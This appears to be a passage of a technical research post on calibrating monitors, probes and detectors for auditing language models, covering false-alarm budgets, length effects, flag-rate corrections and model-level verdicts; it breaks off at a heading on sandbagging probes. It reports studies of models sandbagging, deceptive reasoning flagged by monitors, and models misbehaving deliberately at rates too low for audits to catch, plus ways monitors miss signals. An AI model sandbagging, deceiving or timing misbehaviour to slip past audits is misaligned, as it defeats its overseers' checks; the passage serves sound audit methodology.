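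| 69 | Highest score | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 2nd-highest score | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| 372 | 12th-highest score | 3.2% | 4.8% |

The 69 benign units come from McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data. At that threshold, Gao's probe flagged 1% of benign test inputs and 50% of high-stakes ones. With more benign data, the evaluator could have used a lower threshold and caught more high-stakes inputs within the same limit on false positives.

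Calibration controls only the false alarm rate, so the share of real errors caught still depends on the signal. Schirmer and colleagues applied the same calibration method to two signals for catching wrong solutions to maths problems. With false alarms limited to about 30%, a separate model trained to check each step caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while the solver's own token probabilities caught about half.

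### Why extra tokens and turns don't count

The formula requires independent observations, but turns from one episode share a topic, a task and a style. Suppose a probe flags every turn of episodes about medicine and nothing else, and 2% of benign episodes are about medicine. Its FPR is 2%, whether we count turns or episodes. If an evaluator tests 20 benign episodes of 16 turns each, there is a 67% chance (0.98^20) that none is about medicine and the evaluator sees no false alarms. The 320 turns would then appear to be enough to rule out an FPR of 1% or more.

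Tokens have the same problem, and so do repeated runs of one task. Gao tested probes on ST-WebAgentBench, a set of browser-agent tasks. The test produced 2,237 scored steps from 173 runs, but many runs shared a task template. The separate calibration set contained only 23 independent negative templates, too few even for a 10% budget, so Gao set no threshold despite an AUC of 0.874. A monitor without a threshold never raises a false alarm, but Gao reports this as an abstention instead of an FPR of zero.

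### Checking the threshold on fresh data

A large calibration set doesn't help if the monitor is later used on a different kind of text. In the AgentDojo experiment, Gao calibrated on 100 benign cases for a budget of 10%, and the upper bound on the FPR was 8.9%. On the test set, the probe flagged 14 of 75 benign cases, or 18.7%. If both sets came from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be only 0.2%. The two sets used the same agent and benchmark but different user tasks.

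A detector with an acceptable overall false-alarm rate can still have a high rate on one kind of text. Janga and Zhan set a single threshold for 50-token passages from a mix of sources, allowing a 5% false-alarm rate overall. One detector flagged 13.2% of human-written Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages. This is a reason to count an agent monitor's false alarms separately for coding, email and other common tasks.

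### Thresholds that change with length

False alarms become more common in longer texts when a detector uses the maximum token score. With the mean, short texts are usually the problem, because an average over fewer tokens is noisier. The measurements below come from detectors of AI-written text and watermarks rather than from probes, but these detectors also average token scores and compare the result with a threshold.

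Janga and Zhan derive how far the FPR drifts. If the effective sample size is a fixed share of the length, the standard deviation of the mean shrinks with the square root of the length. A threshold that is z standard deviations above the benign average at length n₀ is therefore only z · √(n/n₀) above it at length n:

FPR(n) = 1 − Φ(z · √(n/n₀))

For a threshold set at a 1% FPR, z is 2.33. With the threshold fixed, the FPR rises to 5.0% at half the length and 12.2% at a quarter, and falls to 0.05% at twice the length.

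The FPR drifts less with length if all of a transcript's scores share an offset, because averaging over more tokens then removes less of the noise. With the correlation of 0.01 used earlier, going from 500 to 125 tokens raises the FPR from 1% to 2.9%, compared with 12.2% for independent scores.

The formula also assumes that the average benign score is the same at every length. This held for Binoculars, a detector that compares how well two models predict a text. With a threshold set to flag 5% of human passages of 200 tokens, it flagged 29.4% of human passages of 10 tokens. A detector based on the average log-probability of each token, with its threshold set the same way, flagged only 1.0% of the 10-token passages, because human-written text scored much lower on average at 10 tokens than at 200. This second detector's threshold was too strict for short passages, so it missed AI-written ones.

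Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, measured similar drift in a detector for watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a developer trains into a model's output. They set a threshold for a 1% FPR at 200 tokens and then shortened the texts:

| Tokens | FPR, 200-token threshold | FPR, threshold for this length | TPR, threshold for this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22.4% | 1.2% | 30.0% |
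| 50 | 8.2% | 0.6% | 71.5% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 0.2% | 93.5% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% |

Each FPR comes from 500 human-written texts, so 0.2% is a single false alarm. In a separate test with 5,000 texts, the FPR was 1.42% at 100 tokens and 0.38% at 500, a much smaller change than the formula predicts. So we can't rely on the formula to correct a threshold and have to measure the FPR at each length.

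One solution is to sort benign transcripts into length bands and calibrate a separate threshold for each band. Janga and Zhan did this at six lengths for three detectors, and the average FPR was within 0.1 points of the 5% target in all 18 combinations. The bands must be narrow, because error rates can vary widely within a broad one. With a single threshold for everything from 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of human passages at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100. Each band also needs its own independent transcripts, so showing an FPR below 1% in five bands takes at least 1,495 transcripts.

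Alternatively, an evaluator can fit the threshold as a function of length, which uses the data more efficiently. For the mean, a + b/√n is a natural choice because the noise shrinks as 1/√n. But the curve has to fit the highest benign scores, which may not follow a normal distribution. When Janga and Zhan set thresholds for Binoculars from a fitted normal distribution, the FPR was 1.1% to 3.2% instead of 5%. A fitted curve therefore also needs to be checked in each length band.

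Correct calibration can't add evidence to a short text. Janga and Zhan's system can withhold a verdict at any length where its true positive rate is clearly below a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars gave verdicts, and only at 200 tokens.

### Warning before a response fails

In their study of endless repetition, De Negri and colleagues also measured how early each alarm came. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three small open-weight models (Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). Claude Sonnet 5 marked the token where each loop began, and human reviewers checked the labels in the test sets.

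One study trained linear probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens before a loop. An alarm went off at the first token that scored above a threshold, which was set so that at most 5% of healthy validation responses raised one. On new responses to similar prompts, the probes flagged 4.5% to 5.6% of healthy responses. On programming and medical prompts from sources outside the training data, they flagged less than 1%.

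De Negri and colleagues separate three tasks: classifying a finished response, detecting a loop that has begun, and warning before it begins. The table shows how the alarm budget affected the last two for probes on the unmodified models:

| Model | Alarm budget | Looping responses flagged | Of these, flagged before the loop | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 1% | 98% | 43% | 38 tokens after loop began |
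| Apertus | 5% | 100% | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Apertus | 10% | 100% | 75% | 253 tokens before |
| Llama | 1% | 97% | 18% | 250 tokens after |
| Llama | 5% | 100% | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Llama | 10% | 100% | 72% | 368 tokens before |
| Mistral | 1% | 89% | 8% | 300 tokens after |
| Mistral | 5% | 99% | 26% | 108 tokens after |
| Mistral | 10% | 99% | 38% | 57 tokens after |

Lowering the allowed false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% barely changed how many of Llama's loops the probe caught, but it cut the share caught in advance from 59% to 18%. An operator who wants to stop loops before they start may therefore have to accept more false alarms than one who only wants to detect loops.

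To show that the response-level AUC ignores timing, De Negri and colleagues altered the scores of an Apertus probe with an AUC of 0.9998. At a 1% budget, 24% of the probe's first alarms came before the loop. Shuffling the scores within each response raised this to 96%, and keeping only the highest score lowered it to 1%. Neither change affected the AUC or the threshold, which depend only on the highest score in each response.

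Length may account for some of the warnings. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically begin later than healthy responses end, and the probes flag longer healthy responses more often. The 5% false positive rate therefore applies mostly to responses shorter than the looping ones, and the rate might be higher for healthy responses of 4,000 tokens.

### Requiring several flags in a row

Waiting for several flagged tokens in a row is a common way to suppress isolated false alarms. De Negri and colleagues compared alarms after 1, 16 and 64 consecutive flags and recalibrated each to the 5% budget. Long runs of high scores are rarer in healthy responses than single high scores, so the threshold fell as the required run grew. For one Mistral probe, trained together with small adjustments to the layers below it, the results were:

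| Consecutive flags required | Loop tokens flagged | Flagged among the 256 tokens before the loop | First alarm before the loop | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.2% | 14.7% | 30.9% | 76 tokens after loop began |
| 16 | 94.0% | 25.5% | 31.1% | 78 tokens after |
| 64 | 96.7% | 35.9% | 29.6% | 103 tokens after |

The lower threshold more than doubled the share of tokens flagged before the loop, but the alarm didn't come earlier. It requires a run of 64 flags, which is complete only 63 tokens after it starts, and this delay offset the time gained by lowering the threshold. A high share of flagged tokens can therefore make a monitor's warning seem earlier than it is.

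### Gemini's weighted error

An alarm budget fixes the FPR and accepts whatever TPR results. Kramár and colleagues instead put weights on the different errors of their cyberattack probes and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted average:

Weighted error = Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight is 50 for the false positive rate (FPR) on ordinary traffic, 5 for the share of attacks missed, and 2 for the FPR on hard negatives, which are harmless prompts about security that resemble attacks. The validation data contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so only the first two weights affected the threshold. The third counted only in the final test score.

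With weights of 50 and 5, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra point of FPR brings at least ten points of TPR. The best threshold is therefore where the slope of the ROC curve is 10. In the normal model, the slope at threshold c is the likelihood ratio e^(d·c − d²/2), which gives

c = d/2 + ln(10)/d.

For d = 2.33 (an AUC of 0.95), c is 2.15, which gives an FPR of 1.6% and a TPR of 57%. If missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5, the slope would have to be 50, which would give an FPR of 0.2% and a TPR of 30%.

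Kramár and colleagues started with a weight of 1 and raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. For the probe they selected, the change raised the FPR on ordinary traffic from 0.2% to 0.7% and lowered the share of short attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6%. Part of the difference may come from training, since they also used the weighted error to choose which trained copy of the probe to keep.

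The weights apply to error rates, so each weight reflects both how bad an error is and how often it can occur. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a weight of 50 on the false-positive rate and 5 on the miss rate means that missing an attack is about 100 times as bad as flagging an ordinary prompt. If attacks were ten times rarer, the same weights would mean that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad.

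The choice of weights can also change which monitor has the lower weighted error. With a weight of 5 for missed attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify each request, had a lower error than the selected probe (2.04% against 2.64%). With a weight of 1, the probe had the lower error (0.88% against 1.32%).

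## From many transcripts to a claim about the model

Once the threshold is fixed, every transcript in an audit has a score and is either flagged or not. The evaluator may want to conclude that the model misbehaved at least once, that it misbehaves in a certain share of its transcripts, or that its scores are generally higher. These claims need different statistics, and adding transcripts affects each one differently.

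| Claim | Statistic | Effect of adding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The model did this at least once | A flagged transcript that a reviewer has confirmed | If the behaviour exists, the chance of finding a case approaches 100% |
| The model does this at rate r | The flag rate, corrected for the detector's errors | Random error shrinks, but errors in the assumed FPR and TPR remain |
| The model's scores are shifted as a whole | The mean transcript score | Even a tiny shift becomes detectable, whatever its cause |

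The same transcripts can support more than one claim. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take the openings of real conversations and have a new model write the next response. They search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and use them to estimate how common misbehaviour will be after release.

### Why "any flag" convicts every model

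Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 60% per transcript, and a misbehaving model misbehaves in 0.5% of its transcripts. If we judge that a model misbehaves if the detector flags even one of its transcripts, we will misjudge a harmless model with probability 1 − 0.99^n after n independent transcripts. A reviewer who reads the misbehaving model's flagged transcripts and makes no mistakes would find a real case with probability 1 − (1 − 0.6 × 0.005)^n.

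| Transcripts | Harmless model has a flag | Misbehaving model has a flag | Misbehaving model has a confirmed flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 73% | 26% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 78% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

In an audit of 500 transcripts, a flag alone is almost no evidence about the model, but a confirmed flag is conclusive if the reviewer is very accurate. If the reviewer wrongly confirms one false flag in 100, a harmless model gets a confirmed flag about once in 10,000 transcripts, so an audit of 10,000 transcripts would have a 63% chance of wrongly judging it harmful.

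A confirmed case doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding one failure from estimating its probability.

A reviewer with little time can start with the highest-scoring transcripts. But the highest score has the same weakness as "any flag" when used as a verdict on the model, because it rises with the number of transcripts just as the highest token score rises with transcript length.

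The upper tail is more useful for forecasting. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) looks at the probability that each test query produces an unwanted output. It forecasts the risk at the scale of a deployment from how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. The forecast depends on future queries resembling the test queries.

### From the flag rate to the misbehaviour rate

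Let r be the share of a model's transcripts that contain the behaviour. The detector flags a share TPR of those and a share FPR of the rest, so the flag rate is

f = TPR · r + FPR · (1 − r) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · r.

Solving for r gives

r = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists have used this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

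In the audit of 500 episodes with 12 flags, f is 2.4%. With an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 60%, the estimate of r is 0.014/0.59, or 2.4%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 4.6%, even if we know the FPR and TPR exactly.

Lower misbehaviour rates take far more transcripts to detect. For r = 0.5%, the flag rate is

f = 0.01 + 0.59 × 0.005 = 0.01295,

or about 1.3%, compared with 1% for a harmless model. To tell the two apart with a 5% one-sided error and 80% power (the chance of detecting the difference), the usual formula requires

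n = [1.645 · √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 · √(0.01295 × 0.98705)]² / 0.00295² ≈ 7,700.

In 7,700 transcripts, we would expect 77 flags from the harmless model and 100 from the misbehaving one.

This formula relies on a normal approximation, which can be very inaccurate. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, tested a similar formula for audits that check whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The formula was meant to give 80% power, but actual power ranged from 1% to 74% across their nine valid test settings. They suspect that the approximation breaks down at the small sample sizes the formula gives. With 7,700 transcripts the error is minor, and an exact calculation gives power of about 76%.

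### An error that more transcripts cannot remove

The figure of 7,700 assumes that the evaluator knows this model's own FPR exactly. If the FPR might be 1.3% instead of 1%, a flag rate of 1.3% could come from a harmless model. Scoring a million transcripts would measure the flag rate precisely but would not show whether the extra flags come from misbehaviour or from a higher FPR. Dividing by TPR − FPR turns an uncertainty of 0.3 percentage points in the FPR into an uncertainty of 0.5 points in r, which is as large as the misbehaviour rate.

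An uncertainty of 0.3 points is realistic. If an evaluator measures an FPR of 1% on 1,000 benign transcripts, its standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000), or 0.31 points. Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines this error with the others. For n audited transcripts, m₀ benign calibration transcripts and m₁ positive ones, it is

Var(r) ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + r² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

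Only the first term shrinks as the audit grows. For r = 0.5% and 100 positive calibration transcripts, the formula gives:

| Audited transcripts | Benign calibration transcripts | Standard error of r |
|---|---|---|
| 7,700 | Unlimited | 0.22 points |
| 7,700 | 10,000 | 0.28 points |
| 7,700 | 1,000 | 0.58 points |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 0.53 points |

With 1,000 benign transcripts, going from 7,700 audited transcripts to an unlimited number barely helps. The TPR matters much less, because its term contains r². Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the calibration labels to minimise the total error, which in this example means labelling about 40 benign transcripts for every positive one.

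The calibration transcripts should also come from the model under audit. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well one judge model recognised correct answers to biology questions. The judge's TPR minus its FPR was 0.53 for answers by one model and 0.18 for answers by another. Using the same error rates for both models can reverse their ranking.

Pinterest uses the flag-rate formula to check its daily estimates of how often users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) recommend applying the correction once the FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the worked case, the FPR is more than three quarters of the measured rate, and reporting the raw 1.3% would overstate the misbehaviour rate by a factor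 of 2.6.

The correction can also change a comparison between models. The American Enterprise Institute, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, reports that a monitor flagged deceptive reasoning in 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking. The monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning, has a TPR of 84%, and 81% of its flags are correct. If that 81% applies to o3, about 0.9% of o3's responses are false flags and its true rate of deception is 4.6%. If the monitor has the same FPR on GPT-5-thinking, that model's true rate is 1.4%, which is 70% lower than o3's. The raw rates differ by only 56%, and the corrected rates also differ by 56% if 81% of the flags are correct for both models.

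### Certifying a model with an imperfect detector

An evaluator may want to show that a model's misbehaviour rate is below some tolerance r₀. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the flag-rate formula into a test for this. The test assumes that the rate is r₀ or higher and certifies the model only if the data contradict that assumption.

The test converts the tolerance into the flag rate that a model exactly at the tolerance would have:

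f₀ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · r₀

It then certifies the model if the observed flag rate is below

c = f₀ − 1.645 · √[f₀(1 − f₀)/n + r₀² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − r₀)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀].

The factor 1.645 limits the chance of certifying an unsafe model to about 5%. The last two terms under the square root account for uncertainty in the TPR and FPR. They make the test stricter when there are few calibration labels, and auditing more transcripts doesn't reduce them.

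With the numbers from the worked case and a tolerance of 0.5%, f₀ is 1.295%. For 7,700 audited transcripts, 1,000 benign calibration transcripts and 100 positive ones, c is 0.74%. A model that never misbehaves has an expected flag rate of 1%, so it would pass about 20% of the time. If we knew the TPR and FPR exactly, c would be 1.08% and the same model would pass 77% of the time. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap".

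In this case, reading transcripts directly works better. A reviewer who reads 598 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no misbehaviour can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%. Calibrating the detector requires reading more transcripts than that. This agrees with a condition derived by Feng and colleagues, under which their test needs a better detector to beat direct labelling as failures get rarer.

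Feng and colleagues' own experiments involved much more common failures. In a simulation with a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 labels from a judge model, the test did better than direct labelling when the judge was accurate but worse when the judge was poor. Tests on toxic comments and on the safety of a chatbot's answers gave similar results. They warn that their normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures, so the figures for a 0.5% tolerance are only approximate.

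### Uniform shifts and rare shifts

Averaging over transcripts dilutes a rare signal just as averaging over tokens does. If a fraction r of the transcript scores rises by D standard deviations, the mean over n transcripts rises by r · D · √n standard errors, with r = 1 for a uniform shift.

Under the normal model, an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 60% correspond to D = 2.58. We can compare rare misbehaviour of this kind with a small shift in all scores, again at a 5% error and 80% power:

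| Change in the scores | Transcripts needed, mean score | Transcripts needed, flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| All rise by 0.1 standard deviations | 620 | 7,500 |
| 0.5% rise by 2.58 standard deviations | 37,000 | 7,700 |

Both changes raise the flag rate from 1% to 1.3%, so an evaluator who looks only at the flag rate could mistake a slight difference in a harmless model's writing for misbehaviour in one transcript out of 200. The mean score helps to distinguish them, because with 7,700 transcripts the uniform shift moves it by almost nine standard errors and the rare misbehaviour by about one.

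*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses both statistics in an audit called IRIS. Some companies resell access to many language models, and a customer who pays for one model may get a cheaper one, either for every request or for a fraction ε of them. IRIS prompts the service for random numbers or strings, because each model produces them with its own biases. A classifier scores how unusual each answer would be for the advertised model.

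If the company uses a substitute model for every answer, IRIS compares the mean score with a threshold. If it uses the substitute for only a fraction ε of answers, IRIS counts "tells", which are answers that score above a threshold few genuine answers exceed. Let a be the share of genuine answers that are tells and q the share of the substitute's answers that are. The overall share of tells is then a + (q − a) · ε, which is the flag-rate formula with different letters, and IRIS inverts it to estimate ε.

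The number of queries depends on how often genuine answers produce tells. If they almost never do, a single tell is enough. To keep the chance of a miss below δ, IRIS then needs about

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε · q)

queries, so halving ε doubles the number. If genuine answers produce tells too, the audit has to detect a small excess over that background. The expected excess grows in proportion to ε · m, but the noise in the count grows with √m. The number of queries therefore grows as 1/ε², and halving ε quadruples it. The cheaper rule applies only if a is much smaller than ε.

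In a test with 17 commercial models, the number of queries IRIS needed grew roughly as 1/ε, where ε is the share of answers replaced. For the median pair of models, it took about 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries to distinguish an honest service from one that replaced 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the answers, with an AUC of 0.95. A stricter version, which fixes the rate of tells from genuine answers in advance, follows the 1/ε² rule. With 80 queries and 30% of answers replaced, it detected the substitution 85% of the time and falsely flagged 1.7% of honest services. These results leave out 54 of the 272 pairs because the models were too hard to tell apart.

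A probe with an FPR of 1% is in the expensive regime when misbehaviour is much rarer than 1%. Having a reviewer check the flags moves the audit into the cheap one, because it brings the FPR close to zero. The table compares the two approaches at 80% power, assuming a TPR of 60% and a reviewer who makes no mistakes:

| Misbehaviour rate | Transcripts needed, flag rate | Transcripts needed, one confirmed flag | Flagged transcripts to read for one confirmed flag |
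|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,100 | 268 | 4 |
| 0.5% | 7,700 | 536 | 7 |
| 0.25% | 29,500 | 1,073 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 179,000 | 2,682 | 28 |

At a misbehaviour rate of 0.1%, an evaluator who reads 28 flagged transcripts avoids scoring more than 170,000 others. But a confirmed flag supports a weaker claim, because it shows only that the behaviour occurs.

### Budgets for rare behaviour

Even a perfect detector needs many transcripts if the behaviour is rare. The formula for ruling out an FPR also gives the number needed for a 99% chance of seeing at least one case:

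n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 4.6/r

*Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) uses this formula to estimate how large an audit would have to be if a model misbehaved on purpose, but rarely. It instructed models to take a harmless, easily recognised action at a specified low rate and measured how low a rate each model could sustain. Larger and newer models could sustain lower rates. The resulting audit sizes range from 13 samples for the weakest model to at least 460,000 for the GPT-5 family. Because the models were following instructions, these results measure ability, not intention.

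An imperfect detector needs more samples: with a TPR of 60%, the number rises from 460,000 to about 767,000. At an FPR of 1%, a reviewer would also have to read more than 7,600 false flags to find one or more real cases.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how high a model's harm rate could be when an evaluation finds no harm. If none of 520 independent prompts produces harm, the rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. If the detector catches only 60% of harmful responses, this limit rises to about 0.96%.

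A clean result is weak evidence about rare behaviour. A model that causes harm on 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of passing a 520-prompt test without an incident, and one that causes harm half as often has a 77% chance, so passing does little to distinguish the two. But for distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, a clean result from 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful response.

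In an audit described on its alignment blog, OpenAI took roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had five of its models each write new final responses. A judge model then checked these responses for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. One case among 100,000 responses corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, and if the true rate were 0.003%, there would be a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. These figures assume that the judge makes no errors. A false positive rate of 0.01% would produce about ten false detections per model in each category.

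Other methods estimate rare probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) changes a model's activations to make harmful outputs more likely. It then uses importance sampling, which weights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a harmful response is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a case.

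*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and allocates more of the sampling budget to partial responses that seem to be heading towards the rare event. Ordinary sampling may need about a million samples to reliably estimate the probability of a 1-in-100,000 event. Both methods estimate the probability of an output for a given prompt, so a claim about the model as a whole also requires a representative set of prompts.

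### Repeated samples of one prompt

All of these budgets are counts of independent transcripts. Suppose a model always misbehaves on 0.5% of prompts and never on the others. An audit of 10,000 different prompts would almost certainly include some of the bad ones. An audit that samples 100 prompts 100 times each also produces 10,000 transcripts, but it has only a 39% chance (1 − 0.995^100) of including any of the bad ones.

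Whether repeated samples are independent depends on the claim. Shihab and colleagues treat all the answers a model gives to one benchmark question as a single observation. Their claim is about the share of questions that were in the model's training data, and repeating a question doesn't add a new one to the sample. IRIS can send one prompt 80 times and count 80 observations, because it tests which model answers that prompt each time.

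In most audits, repeated samples of a prompt add some information, but less than new prompts would. The formula for the effective sample size of correlated tokens applies here too. With m samples per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, n transcripts are worth

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, 120 prompts received 20 answers each. The correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407.

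The correlation can be much higher. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same item ten times and found that the ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Responses to paraphrases of the same prompt can also be correlated. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the responses to them. For one of its measurements, treating every response as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

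Published results don't always make the unit clear. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. The model answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 responses, but the card doesn't report how many were harmful. We can estimate that 0.3% to 3.1% of prompts elicit harm, but we can't estimate the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

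Kaur also warns against counting every prompt in an adaptive attack as an independent trial. An expert who tries 100 prompts, choosing each one based on the previous answers, has run one trial. Running another would require starting again with a different expert or a new random seed.

For a fixed number of transcripts, using more prompts with fewer samples of each is therefore usually better. If *Who Gets Named* had used 600 prompts with four answers each and the correlation had stayed the same, its 2,400 answers would have been equivalent to about 1,350 independent ones instead of 407.

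## Calibrating the verdict against other models

In the audit with 12 flags in 500 episodes, the estimate of 5 false flags used a false positive rate measured on another model. If some harmless models produce 3 flags in 500 episodes and others produce 15, then 12 flags are weak evidence. The evaluator has to score several harmless models to learn how much they vary.

### The sample size is the number of models

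On a model-level ROC curve, each model has a single score, such as its flag rate, its mean transcript score or the misbehaviour rate from the flag-rate formula. The positives are models that misbehave, and the negatives are benign models. An evaluator who runs each of ten benign models for 500 episodes of 4,800 tokens collects 24 million token scores but only ten negatives.

The number of models a study needs depends on whether each label applies to a whole model or to a single reply. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) illustrates this with small neural networks trained to carry out audits. In one task, the network estimated a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. Each classifier has only one fairness gap and so provides only one label, so Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 classifiers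 to get enough labels. In another task, the network recognised lies. Each reply had its own label, so four large language models were enough.

A verdict on a whole language model is like the fairness gap in that each model has one label. But language models cost far more to train than small classifiers, so researchers usually test such verdicts on a handful of models.

With so few models, a perfect result can easily be luck. In a ranking of two bad and three benign models, the bad ones can occupy ten pairs of places, only one of which is the top two. A detector that scores models at random therefore reaches an AUC of 1 in one test out of ten. In one test out of five, it puts at least five of the six bad–benign pairs in the right order, which gives an AUC of at least 0.83. With five bad and five benign models, its chance of a perfect ranking falls to 1 in 252.

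False positive rates are just as hard to estimate. The limits given earlier for benign transcripts also apply to models. If none of m independent benign models triggers a false alarm, the 95% upper limit on the model-level FPR is 1 − 0.05^(1/m). If the evaluator sets the threshold at the highest of the m scores, a new benign model of the same kind exceeds that threshold with probability 1/(m + 1).

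| Benign models | 95% upper limit on the FPR | Chance that a new benign model exceeds the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 63% | 25% |
| 5 | 45% | 17% |
| 10 | 26% | 9% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.7% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.3% |

An audit with a clean record on ten benign models could therefore still wrongly accuse one benign model in four.

### What a positive verdict is worth

Just as most flagged episodes can be false alarms when deception is rare, most flagged models can be benign when few of the audited models are bad. Suppose an audit flags 90% of bad models and 10% of benign ones, and 5% of all audited models are bad. Among 1,000 models, it flags 45 of the 50 bad ones and 95 of the 950 benign ones. The chance that a flagged model is really bad is

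45 / (45 + 95) = 32%.

A negative verdict is more informative in this example. The audit clears 5 bad models and 855 benign ones, so a cleared model has a 0.6% chance of being bad, down from 5% before the audit.

The prior, which is the share of audited models that are bad, matters as much as the error rates. Test collections usually contain many bad models. If two in five are bad, the same audit's positive verdicts are right 86% of the time. A detector can therefore do well in a test and still be wrong about most of the models it flags in practice, if bad models are rare there.

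Uncertainty about the FPR makes this worse. If ten benign models without a false alarm are the only evidence, the FPR could be as high as 26%. At a 5% prior and a TPR of 90%, a positive verdict would then be right only 15% of the time. It would be right at least half the time only if the FPR were below 4.7%, and showing that takes 62 benign models without a false alarm.

A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first test's. If such a test has the same error rates and also flags the model, the chance that the model is bad rises from 32% to 81%. The second flag adds little if both tests react to the same harmless feature of the model, such as an odd writing style.

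### Aligning scores with a reference model

An evaluator with too few benign models for an ROC curve can at least compare the audited model with a reference model they believe to be benign. But a probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so each model needs its own probe, and the two probes' scores may not have the same zero point.

The UK AI Security Institute ran into this problem in a blind test of sandbagging, which it described with FAR.AI and Anthropic in December 2025 in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A model sandbags when it hides its abilities by doing badly on purpose, for instance in an evaluation of dangerous skills. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tasks, and another team had to find out which ones. The second team could compare each model with a single reference, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, but was not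 allowed to compare the five models with each other.

The second team trained linear probes on each model, using true and false statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. To score a transcript, Taylor and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over its tokens. They then aligned the models with the help of control conversations, which are harmless exchanges where no model has a reason to deceive. They shifted each model's scores until its median on the controls matched the reference model's:

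aligned score = score − (model's control median) + (reference model's control median)

Suppose the audited model has a median score of 2.5 on the test tasks and 1.0 on the controls, while the reference model has −1.5 and −2.0. Before alignment, the audited model scores 4.0 points higher than the reference on the test tasks. Its aligned score is 2.5 − 1.0 − 2.0 = −0.5, which is only 1.0 point above the reference's −1.5. The other 3.0 points came from the difference between the two models' zero points.

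The result depends on the choice of controls. If a broader set gave the audited model a control median of 2.0 and left the reference model's unchanged, the remaining difference would vanish. Something similar happened with Maple, one of the three benign models. During the test, the controls were a few simple exchanges, such as a greeting and a question about the capital of France. Maple's task scores were high compared with its scores on these controls, which made the team suspicious. When Taylor and colleagues switched the controls to Alpaca, a much larger and more varied collection of instructions, after the test, the effect disappeared.

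Controls should be similar to the test tasks, because otherwise a difference in content can look like a difference in honesty. But the evaluator also needs to be sure that the model behaves well on the controls, which is harder when they closely resemble the test tasks. If a bad model's activations look deceptive on the controls too, the alignment subtracts part of the signal and may hide the problem.

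### What the probes found in the sandbagging test

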